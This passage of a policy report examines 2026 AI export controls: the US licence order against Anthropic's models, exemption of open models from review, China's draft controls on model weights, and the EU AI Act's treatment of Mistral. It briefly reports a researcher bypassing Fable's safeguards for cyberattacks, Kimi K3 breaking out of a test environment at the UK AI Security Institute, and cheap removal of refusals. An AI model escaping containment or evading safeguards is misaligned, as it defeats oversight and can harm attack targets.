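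Encryption is a weaker comparison for AI when it comes to foreign supply. A few good mathematicians anywhere can write strong encryption, while a leading AI model takes far more money and thousands of scarce chips. In 2000, foreign competitors made American controls on encryption largely futile. Only China now supplies comparable open AI models in quantity, so an agreement that included China could work.

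### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of a licence requirement that officials imposed by letter rather than by regulation. Amazon had told officials that one of its researchers could get round Fable's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks, as Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, passed on the warning. Anthropic replied that the same weakness affected models that had been on sale for months.

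Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter on 12 June. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes its main terms. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any country, or to give access to any foreign person wherever they were. This included its own foreign employees, even those working in the United States. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. It called the order disproportionate and said that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

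Lutnick relied on two powers, described by the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department impose interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Bureau notify a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Such a notice can stay private, and Commerce never published this one.

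Neither power fits the order well. The regulation on military intelligence covers a short list of countries, but the letter applied to all foreigners, including Canadians and Japanese. Lutnick did not explain how a foreign intelligence service might use the models. The statute offers broader authority but still requires an export, and it is unclear whether letting a customer question a model online counts as one.

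In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce told companies that remote use of software was not an export if the customer received neither the code nor the technology behind it. A bill before Congress would give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't already have that power. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that, under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to their home country only if the technology is actually released. People who use Fable see its answers but not its weights.

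The essay suggests that the government's best argument is distillation. If a rival can rebuild much of a model by collecting its answers, then giving access to the model may amount to releasing it slowly. According to the essay, this probably would not persuade a court, because export law does not treat giving a foreigner a finished program inside the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code.

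According to the essay, Anthropic could also plausibly invoke the published-information exclusion. The government's theory that answering a question releases the model helps this defence, because it implies that Anthropic had released Fable to any member of the public who subscribed, and the regulation lists subscriptions open to everyone among the ways of publishing technology. The defence's weak point is that subscribers never received the weights and had to accept Anthropic's conditions of use. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

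The US government eased and then lifted the controls before any court ruled on them. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic said the approved partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with additional safeguards, but Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions even though it no longer required a licence.

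Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Ten days before the first letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that made government review of new models voluntary. Anthropic's model nevertheless became available again only after officials approved it. That month, OpenAI reportedly accepted government approval of some of its customers without receiving such a letter.

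The order shows that the administration would accept a heavy cost to a leading American company when it feared an attack. Investors valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion, and it had recently filed confidentially to go public. But the order is weak evidence of a settled government view, because one department acted quickly and largely alone. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The order also concerned hacking rather than weapons of mass destruction.

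### Macron's objection

President Emmanuel Macron of France raised the matter days later at the G7 summit, which France was hosting. At a lunch with Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, he warned of the consequences if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". He said this would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies that sell it, according to the National Law Review.

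A French company that depends on Fable can lose access because a foreign government sent a letter that the company never sees. Macron's point about American companies is commercial, since customers who fear a sudden cut-off will buy elsewhere or download a model. Many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese. The order thus weakened the administration's own campaign for American AI abroad, although it was meant only to reduce a security risk.

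Macron objected to one country having sole power to cut off access. His objection would not necessarily apply to a control that the Security Council adopted, since France has a veto there. A government that dislikes depending on American discretion might prefer an international rule, provided Washington did not run it.

### Leaving open models out of testing

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 let companies offer their most advanced models to the government for voluntary review for up to 30 days before release. At a closed meeting on 4 August, officials described the White House's testing framework to American AI companies and said it would not cover open-weight models.

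The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so public knowledge of it comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) relies on three such sources, and Bloomberg and CNN had their own. The outlets agree on the exemption, so it is fairly certain, but the finer details are less so. The headline of Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) stresses that American open models are exempt, while The Straits Times stresses that Chinese ones are. Both are correct because the framework covers only closed American models.

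According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, the review applies to closed models with the "most advanced" cyber defence and attack abilities, as measured by benchmarks. Developers and officials may disagree about which models those are. Some people in the industry doubted that the review was really voluntary, since releasing a model without it would be risky for a company. They had good reason to doubt it, given what happened to Anthropic in June.

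No official gave a full public explanation for exempting open models. Cairncross, the national cyber director, came closest when he praised open-source AI and then called for a flexible framework in which companies and government share information. Another possible reason is that the best open models still trailed the best closed ones at hacking. Technology companies had also lobbied against limits on open models, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that open models help long-term development and security.

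There is also a practical reason. Moonshot has little reason to send an unreleased model to American officials, and Washington cannot order it to. Testing only American open models would have delayed them while their Chinese competitors published freely. CAISI can still test any open model after release, as it did with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but that is too late to keep people from downloading it.

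The exemption was a defeat for Amodei, who wants mandatory safety reviews for both open and closed models. Nobody can recall published weights, which supports his position. But his company, Anthropic, sells closed models and competes with free ones, so it would benefit from a mandatory review that cost its rivals more. That is a reason to examine his argument carefully, though it could still be right.

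Some officials had considered restricting open models but had not prevailed by August. Partly in response to complaints that the government handled models case by case, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an independent agency in which AI companies would have a significant say in safety reviews. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms largely regulate themselves under government supervision. Bloomberg could not establish whether the agency would be part of Trump's order or a separate scheme.

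The exemption may not last. People familiar with the plan told American media that the government might review open models later if their abilities rose sharply, Xinhua reported. The lag on cyber tasks is now so short that an open model could within a year reach the level that alarmed officials in Mythos. The framework concerns hacking, so the exemption is little guide to how Washington would treat an open model that helped people make a biological weapon.

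### Distillation and the chips behind Kimi K3

In July 2026, shortly after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, White House science adviser Kratsios accused the company of illegally acquiring Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, and of copying abilities from American models through distillation. Amodei had also suggested that Chinese models broke American rules, and Bessent and other senior officials shared his concern.

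The two charges are legally different. Export law forbids selling Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, so anyone who supplied them would have committed an offence. Its scale is uncertain. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot used about 20,000 Nvidia chips, a substantial part of its capacity, under an agreement with Alibaba, but could not say how many Blackwells the government believed Moonshot had.

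Distillation usually breaks the provider's terms of use and may involve false accounts, but anyone who buys access receives the answers legitimately. American companies had complained to officials about distillation for most of 2026. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of systematically querying its models to extract their abilities.

The dates make the strongest form of one part of Kratsios's accusation hard to accept. Anthropic released Fable 5 only days before switching it off on 12 June, and restored access on 1 July. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so it had a few days in June and about two weeks in July to collect Fable's answers. Those answers could have improved the last stage of K3's training but could hardly account for the whole model. Moonshot may have distilled earlier American models for longer.

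Washington could still put Moonshot on its list of restricted foreign firms, which would stop American suppliers from dealing with it, and prosecute anyone who sold the company chips illegally. Neither step would remove existing copies of K3, and the one American control written for models does not cover published weights. Officials could also put pressure on the model's users. The National Law Review warns American companies with export-control obligations that how they use a Chinese model could violate those obligations.

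Beijing could respond to such measures by repeating Xi's objection to stretching national security too far, and could add that American companies built their own models largely from other people's writing. But China's draft controls of October 2026, which also use a size threshold, suggest that Beijing now considers some models too valuable or too dangerous to let go.

If distillation works as well as American companies fear, it undermines Washington's distinction between closed and open models. Even if a government guards a closed model's weights and approves its customers, a rival may still copy some of its abilities through the API and publish a model that has them. The Commerce Department would then have to restrict access much more strictly, which would revive Macron's complaint, or control publication, which American policy has so far avoided.

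### Where Washington will accept control

American officials have restricted models when they could enforce and reverse the restrictions themselves. Under Biden they required licences for closed weights, and under Trump they stopped an American company from serving foreigners. Both administrations left published weights unrestricted for similar reasons. Files that were already public could not be recalled by requiring a licence, and restricting only American developers would help Chinese ones.

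That pattern fits some of the five duties better than others. A duty to secure unreleased weights resembles the Bureau's approach in January 2025, when it set security conditions for foreign companies to receive weights without a licence. A duty to test closed models would make a voluntary American programme compulsory, which the administration opposes. A duty to license publication would require Washington to give up the exclusion for open weights. Commerce wrote that exclusion into its regulations and has made exceptions to it before, so the obstacle is partly political, though developers would certainly raise free speech in court.

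A binding resolution would also take away the flexibility that the government used in June 2026. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on Anthropic and lifted it 18 days later without asking anyone abroad. A Security Council decision with no end date stays in force until the Council votes to change or end it, and any permanent member can veto that. The United States would therefore need China's and Russia's consent to relax a rule on its own companies' models, so it has reason to resist even a rule whose purpose it supports. An expiry date in the resolution would remove most of that objection.

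## China's draft export controls on advanced models, October 2026

On 16 October 2026, in Announcement No. 48, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed requiring a licence to export the weights of China's largest and best-ranked models. Companies would probably also need a licence to publish those weights, which American officials have so far not required. The proposal is the strongest evidence against the view that Beijing would never restrict weights. But the ministries also promised to license open-source releases almost automatically, so the rule may block far fewer releases than it covers.

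### What the ministries proposed

The announcement would add 40 technologies to a catalogue that China first published in 2001. Companies may not export technologies in the catalogue's prohibited category and need a licence to export those in its restricted category, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). In recent years Beijing has used the catalogue mainly for industries that China dominates, such as rare earths, magnets and battery materials, as ChinaTalk (2026) notes.

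The draft adds 40 entries, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. Six of the AI entries prohibit exports and 17 restrict them, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a commentary by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the entries in English. The prohibited technologies include AI tools that write malicious code and alter it to avoid detection, if they meet set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The draft would also ban exports of high-performance AI agents used in such systems, and of models trained on "core data", the category that Chinese law protects most strictly.

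The restricted entries include tools that find flaws in software, AI chip designs, and translation software for China's minority languages. The most important entry for open models covers the core technology of large models, meaning the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training and running a model efficiently. A company that published its weights but kept its training code private would still hold controlled technology.

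Another restricted entry covers models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that a company could need a licence to send such a model's weights abroad even if the data never left China. The ministries would exempt a model if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and the company met other conditions, for example that the model did not reproduce the important data in its answers.

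### Three triggers, and the models that cross them

The draft would require an export licence for a large model's core technology if the model met any one of three tests. ChinaTalk checked Chinese models against these tests using Epoch AI's figures as of 20 October 2026. The table adds Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba released in November.

| Trigger | Chinese models that meet it |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | None known; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
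| At least two trillion parameters | Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B and Qwen4-Max |
| A place in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export | Depends on which rankings officials accept |

The compute trigger has no effect yet, because the largest Chinese training runs would have to grow fivefold to reach it. The trigger matches the threshold in the American rule of January 2025, and the ministry said it had consulted international practice.

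The parameter trigger suits China's industry better than an operations count, which understates the capability of its mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Meituan had no model above two trillion parameters in October, but ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed that size. Developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could avoid the trigger by staying just below two trillion.

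The ranking test is the hardest to apply. The ministries refer to "mainstream" Chinese and foreign evaluators and large industrial platforms but do not name any. The rankings can cover overall performance, specialised tasks, worldwide use, training efficiency or safety, so a company might need a licence because its model ranks among the safest in the world.

Much smaller models could fall under this test. In February 2026 Chinese developers held eight of the top ten places in a Hugging Face ranking of open models, according to People's Daily Online's *国産大規模言語モデルが世界首位に！トップ10のうち8つが中国製* (2026). A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, a fifth of the size trigger, ranked first. Officials might not accept the ranking as a global one because it left out closed models.

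A place in the top ten is also a poor measure of danger. There will always be ten models at the top, whether or not any of them could help an attacker, and a dangerous model drops out once enough others overtake it. The ministry plans to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced, which makes sense for protecting a commercial lead, but a model that can help someone attack a hospital is still dangerous after better models appear.

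### What falls outside the controls

The Ministry of Commerce published questions and answers with the announcement, and ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces them. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves abroad from China, so the result for the same model depends on how the company delivers it.

| How a company delivers a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
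|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software service | No export licence |
| As a lightweight version on a customer's device | No export licence |
| On the company's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| By handing the weights to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |
| By publishing the weights for anyone | Licence, apparently automatic |
| By supplying weights that are already public | No export licence |

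The ministry does not consider selling access through an API to be a transfer of technology. Commerce Secretary Lutnick took the opposite position in his June order to Anthropic. The Chinese approach gives companies a mild reason to keep their largest models closed, because selling access from servers in China would need no export licence.

It also makes publishing weights easier than selling them privately. A developer would need an ordinary licence to give its weights to one foreign cloud company, but it could publish them under an automatic licence, and that company could then download them. The American rule had the same oddity.

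Moonshot's terms for K3 do not fully match either case, because large hosting companies need a contract with Moonshot as well as the public file. The ministry has not said whether signing such a contract for a future model would count as a separate export. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thinks the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud providers, as Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

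It is also unclear which models on customers' devices are exempt, because the ministry did not define "lightweight". Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to assume that a product is exempt just because they call it an on-device model.

### Whether a new release would need a licence

The ministries exclude technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. This protects K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July, but leaves unclear how the controls would apply to unreleased models.

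The ministry's answers list the open-sourcing of AI technology among the kinds of "technology export" that would qualify for automatic licences. The best reading is therefore that the ministry considers publication an export, so a developer would need a licence to publish a new model above any of the triggers, and would normally get it at once.

The alternative is that a model leaves the controls when it is published, so publishing it never breaks the rule. That would make the automatic licence pointless. It would also let companies escape the outright prohibitions because, according to Akin, the exclusion for public technology applies to every AI entry. A developer could legally export a prohibited hacking tool by publishing it.

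The licence may not be fully automatic. The ministry said that companies could "basically" export as soon as they filed, which leaves officials some room to object. Akin notes that the ministries have not released all the details, and Colville told the *South China Morning Post* that the practical meaning was unclear.

The automatic licence matters because the ordinary procedure is slow and poorly suited to open-weight releases. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) describes two stages. An exporter must first apply for permission to negotiate, which officials decide on within 30 working days. After signing a contract, it applies for the licence itself, which takes up to 15 more. Together the stages can take nine weeks, a long delay for companies that release a new model every few months. The procedure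 is also designed around a contract with a foreign customer, which a developer that posts its weights on Hugging Face does not have.

Automatic licences would be available only for restricted technologies. If officials decided that a general-purpose model met the thresholds for malicious code, its developer could not publish it. A developer therefore has good reason to weaken a model's hacking abilities before release.

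### The duty already in force

The licensing rules are still a draft, but the ministries also created a registration duty that took effect on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) sets out its terms. Before exporting any of the 40 technologies, a company must tell the ministry who will receive it, where, for what use and at what expected price. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses Chinese technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign control and the technology passes with it. It also covers exports already under way, and the ministry can add other cases by notice.

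Publishing a model is not among the named cases. But a developer that releases a model under the MIT licence permits people abroad to use it, which is at least close to licensing it for use abroad. The registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk says may refer to open-source releases.

At least two developers acted as though publication counted as export. On 22 October Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the steps for open-sourcing their models and authorising their use overseas. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) described this as approval, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal say that registration and licensing are different systems. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro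 para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the account did not identify the models or the destinations.

Lianhe Zaobao, citing Reuters, reported in *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* that MiniMax had confirmed registering the open release of some recent and forthcoming models. DeepSeek's registration is more puzzling because none of its released models reached the compute or size trigger. It may have expected a high ranking, had a larger model ready, or registered as a precaution.

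The quick registrations suggest that the system is not delaying releases. They are weaker evidence about the future licences, since officials had an incentive to show worried foreign users that exports were continuing.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Ding and Anderson still described the rules as a draft two days later. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's commentary, posted on 3 December, also treats them as a proposal, but it seems to have been written before the consultation ended. No published final catalogue has been found.

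Earlier revisions took six months to a year. The ministries proposed changes on 2 January 2025 and put them into effect that July, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. A draft from late 2022 became final in December 2023. At that pace the AI rules would take effect between spring and autumn 2027, though the ministries may move faster this time because they consulted companies beforehand.

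The final rules could also be looser than the draft. After hearing from industry, the ministries finalized the 2022 draft with several new entries for advanced technologies narrowed or clarified, according to *因时而变* (段, 鲁 and colleagues, 2024), a commentary by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun.

### How the proposal softened

The October draft is milder than what officials reportedly considered in the summer. In July the Ministry of Commerce met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, both open and closed, according to a Reuters report that Graham Webster examines in Transpacifica. UDN's *中美AI角力 美科企連署呼籲推動開放權重AI模型的發展* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that regulators planned to stop foreign users from downloading weights but still let them use Chinese models through the cloud.

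By October that plan had become a licence that developers would normally receive when they filed for it. Two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng said the ministries had kept adjusting the AI entries over several months and had taken up a number of companies' concerns, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). Their account comes through state media, which would want to show that the ministries had listened to companies. The July reports came from unnamed sources and may have described one option among several. Still, the sequence is what one would expect if China's open developers had persuaded the ministry to protect their business.

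### Why Beijing wants the controls

Analysts and officials give four main reasons for the controls, and each explains some entries better than others.

The first aim is to keep valuable technology in China. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, said that updating the catalogue would prevent advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked", according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). He was probably thinking of deals like Meta's attempt to buy Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta signed the deal in December 2025, and Chinese authorities later forced the companies to undo it. A similar sale would now fall under the registration duty.

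Automatically licensing open releases would still leave some technology protected. A foreign rival can study published weights for free, but developers usually keep their training code private, and the draft would still control a private sale of that code. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary, makes a similar distinction. Its author thinks Beijing accepts ordinary exchange and licensing but wants to stop foreigners from taking whole technology platforms and their ownership.

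The HK01 article also describes the controls as a bargaining counter. Washington restricts chips and the tools to make them, and Beijing can now restrict technologies in which China leads. Beijing made a similar move in 2020, when it added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing it can stop the outflow of open models without doing so.

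The ministry denied that the controls targeted any country, and their leverage extends only to future models. Even so, a government can approve nearly every license and hold the system in reserve, causing little disruption until it decides to use it.

Officials discuss cyberattacks more directly than any other danger. The ministry's spokesperson warned that non-state actors could threaten China's security and everyone else's if they obtained tools that write malicious code, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

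This motive explains the prohibitions, for which the ministries offer no automatic licences, better than it explains the entry for large models. If officials thought the biggest models were too dangerous to spread, they would not promise to clear publication on filing. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets, so the concern about attacks overlaps with the wish to protect technology.

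The entries on core and important data reflect a fourth concern, that a model's weights might carry sensitive Chinese information abroad. They would apply to models of any size and have little to do with how advanced a model is.

The most convincing explanation for the controls on leading models' weights is that Beijing wants to know what is leaving the country and to be able to stop it later. ChinaTalk thinks the ministries are using the registrations to collect information before they make a final decision on licences. This explanation also makes more sense of the ranking test, which gives officials a say over whichever Chinese models foreigners currently value most.

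### What the companies did next

In November Alibaba released Qwen4-Max as a closed model. It was above the size trigger, so publishing its weights would probably have required a licence under the draft, while offering it through an API would not have. But Alibaba had been keeping its largest models closed since at least the spring. The draft may have confirmed the decision, but it is hard to show that the draft caused it, particularly as a licence to publish would have been nearly automatic.

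Other companies kept publishing their models but reduced what the models could do. Tencent cut cyber functions from Hy4, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson, who link both decisions to the proposed export ban. The companies had other reasons too. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that month that models' abilities in cyber, and soon in biology, would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". China's planning ministry was also speeding up new safety standards for developers.

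Some of the caution predated the draft. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and alerted organisations to weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August. That summer, Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute but did not try to enter other organisations' websites.

It is uncertain how much safer the reduced models are. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, said that removing offensive material from the training data balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect". Ding and Anderson do not report independent tests of how robust the reductions are.

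A state-owned company was still releasing open-weight models six weeks after the announcement. On 29 November, unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) reported that China Telecom had released one trained on 8,192 Huawei chips. The model has 285 billion parameters, about a seventh of the licensing rule's size threshold, so its release does not test the rule.

ChinaTalk pointed out that companies had an incentive to publish large models quickly, because the final rules would not cover models that were already public. Alibaba had a model ready above the trigger but did not rush to publish it.

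### From a national licence to an international duty

A government that already licenses weights would find it easier to carry out a Security Council duty to license them. China would already have a licensing authority, thresholds, an application form and past decisions to draw on. Its diplomats would also find it harder to argue that licensing weights stretches national security too far, since their own government had proposed it. The Ministry of Commerce has described the controls as a contribution to international AI governance, and its warning about non-state actors is similar to the concern behind Resolution 1540.

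The draft could also affect how that resolution applies. The resolution's "related materials" include technology on a national control list, and the final catalogue would put the weights of some Chinese models on such a list. If one of those models could help design a biological weapon, a government could argue that the resolution already covers its weights. Beijing could answer that the catalogue is a trade measure, and Akin notes that the catalogue is separate from China's controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It is unclear whether one state's list creates duties for other states, a question that the American control on closed weights also raises.

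But the controls are attractive to Beijing largely because it can change them at will. Officials can move a threshold, remove an entry or slow a licence without consulting another government. They can also favour friendly states, and the ministry has promised easier exports to members of WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation that China founded in July, for training, shared technology and joint rule-making. A Council duty with common criteria would make such favours harder to justify. If it required states to refuse licences for dangerous models, it would also remove the choice that the automatic licence preserves.

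The draft therefore makes China less likely to veto binding international controls out of opposition to any control of weights, but it barely changes the chance that China would veto them to keep that decision for itself. The US government showed the same preference for deciding alone in its dealings with Anthropic in June.

The draft's biology controls suggest that Beijing would accept a stricter rule about AI models that help people make pathogens than about weights in general. The ministries proposed to prohibit exports of technology for gain-of-function work, which gives dangerous microbes new abilities, and for growing such microbes through successive generations to steer how they adapt. They offered no automatic licence for either, and they listed the exclusion for published technology only under AI. The ministry said the ban would protect people everywhere as well as China. However,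 none of the AI entries that Akin describes concerns models that help people make pathogens.

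## France, Britain and Russia: what each has at stake in open models

France, Britain and Russia publish far fewer leading models than China or the United States, but each has a veto on the UN Security Council. France is the most useful case. It is home to Mistral AI, Europe's best-known developer of open-weight models, and it is already subject to a binding law on such models, the European Union's AI Act, which it had to negotiate with other governments.

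### Mistral and the French state

Mistral is three years old. Davies (2025) put its value at €6 billion in May 2025 and noted its contracts with the French government. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by Samsung, according to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The Ministry of the Armed Forces signed an agreement with Mistral in January, and the company says it also works with France Travail, the national employment agency.

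Macron complained in June 2026 that Washington could switch off American models overnight. Mistral responds to that risk by publishing its models' weights. Pierre Stock, its vice-president of science, says in Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* that this guarantees nobody can ever cut off access, because copies will be all over the internet. Regulators dislike published weights because they can't cut off access either. Guillaume Lample, a Mistral co-founder, adds that some customers could not use closed models to defend themselves against cyberattacks because the providers limited their access.

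Mistral also gains from other countries' open models. In August 2026 it began selling access to models from other developers, starting with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, according to CNA's *France's Mistral launches AI model it says outperforms some Chinese rivals*. A rule that stopped Chinese companies from publishing open models would remove Mistral's strongest competitors, but also a product it sells.

### How France resisted binding duties in 2023

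The AI Act began as a law on uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to add duties for developers of general-purpose models, then called foundation models. On 9 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy unexpectedly opposed this in a technical committee of the member states. Parliament's representatives reportedly left the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss, according to *AI Act at risk* (2023) by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The firm attributes the reversal to pressure from national companies and says that Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha were especially worried.

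The three governments then wrote a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead (Reuters, in Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). Euractiv (2023), which saw the paper, reported that there would be no sanctions at first. AI experts objected in a letter to the German government on 28 November.

France could not have stopped the law alone. EU ministers adopt such laws by qualified majority, and blocking one takes at least four governments that represent more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy met the population threshold but needed a fourth government. Negotiators agreed a compromise in December 2023. Macron complained within days that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced, but in February 2024 France joined the other member states in endorsing the text.

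### What the AI Act requires of open models

The compromise set binding duties but lightened them for open-source developers.

| Kind of general-purpose model | What its provider must do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data |
| Ordinary, under a free and open-source licence | Have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data |
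| With systemic risk, open or closed | All the duties of an ordinary model; notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft |

To qualify for the relief, a provider must publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information and must not charge for the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A model with systemic risk does not qualify, however open its licence.

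Systemic risk is, roughly, a large-scale danger from the abilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in both the Biden administration's rule and China's draft. The largest known Chinese training run, at about 2 × 10²⁵, would exceed the law's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed it, which may be before training ends. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges that the model's abilities or impact are equivalent.

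A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but not by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. Because the comparison is with the most advanced models at the time, a company that stays a few months behind them can always make this argument, even if its newest model is more dangerous than the models that worried legislators in 2023. The provider has to prove its case, and the duties apply until the Commission accepts it.

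Under these duties, a provider notifies the Commission and may then release the model without waiting for approval. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, according to its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall would not affect weights already downloaded.

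The rules also impose few obligations on people who modify open models. According to CADE, someone who changes a model may legally become its provider, particularly if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. This spares a hospital that adapts a model to its own records, and largely spares someone who trains away a model's refusals, because doing so takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

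The Commission accepts a voluntary code of practice as one way to comply. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a safety chapter that applies to models with systemic risk and centres on assessing them before release and monitoring them afterwards. Signatories must always consider whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Mistral had feared binding rules in 2023, but Europe Alternatives' directory entry *Mistral AI* lists it as having signed the code, a detailed version of those rules, in July 2025.

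### Where Mistral's 2026 models fall

Mistral's licences have become stricter as its models have grown.

| Released | Model | Licence | Likely treatment under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Large 3 | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence | Ordinary, by Mistral's own label |
| March 2026 | Small 4 | Apache 2.0 | Probably ordinary, with relief |
| Spring 2026 | Medium 3.5 | Modified MIT licence | Unclear |
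| October 2026 | Large 4 | Mistral's own licence | Probably no relief; systemic risk likely but unconfirmed |

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0*, a page for customers and regulators, classifies Large 3 simply as a general-purpose model. News.at found that Mistral's documents do not show how the company classifies Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, roughly 50 billion of them active at a time.

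Mistral has apparently not published the number of operations it used to train the model, but outsiders can estimate it. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* reports that the company used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. StartupCafe's *Startup-ul francez Mistral lansează un nou model de inteligenţă artificială*, citing CNBC, reports that training took two months. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the whole cluster could have done about 5 × 10²⁵ in that time. A fifth of that would cross the EU's threshold, and training runs usually achieve a larger share.

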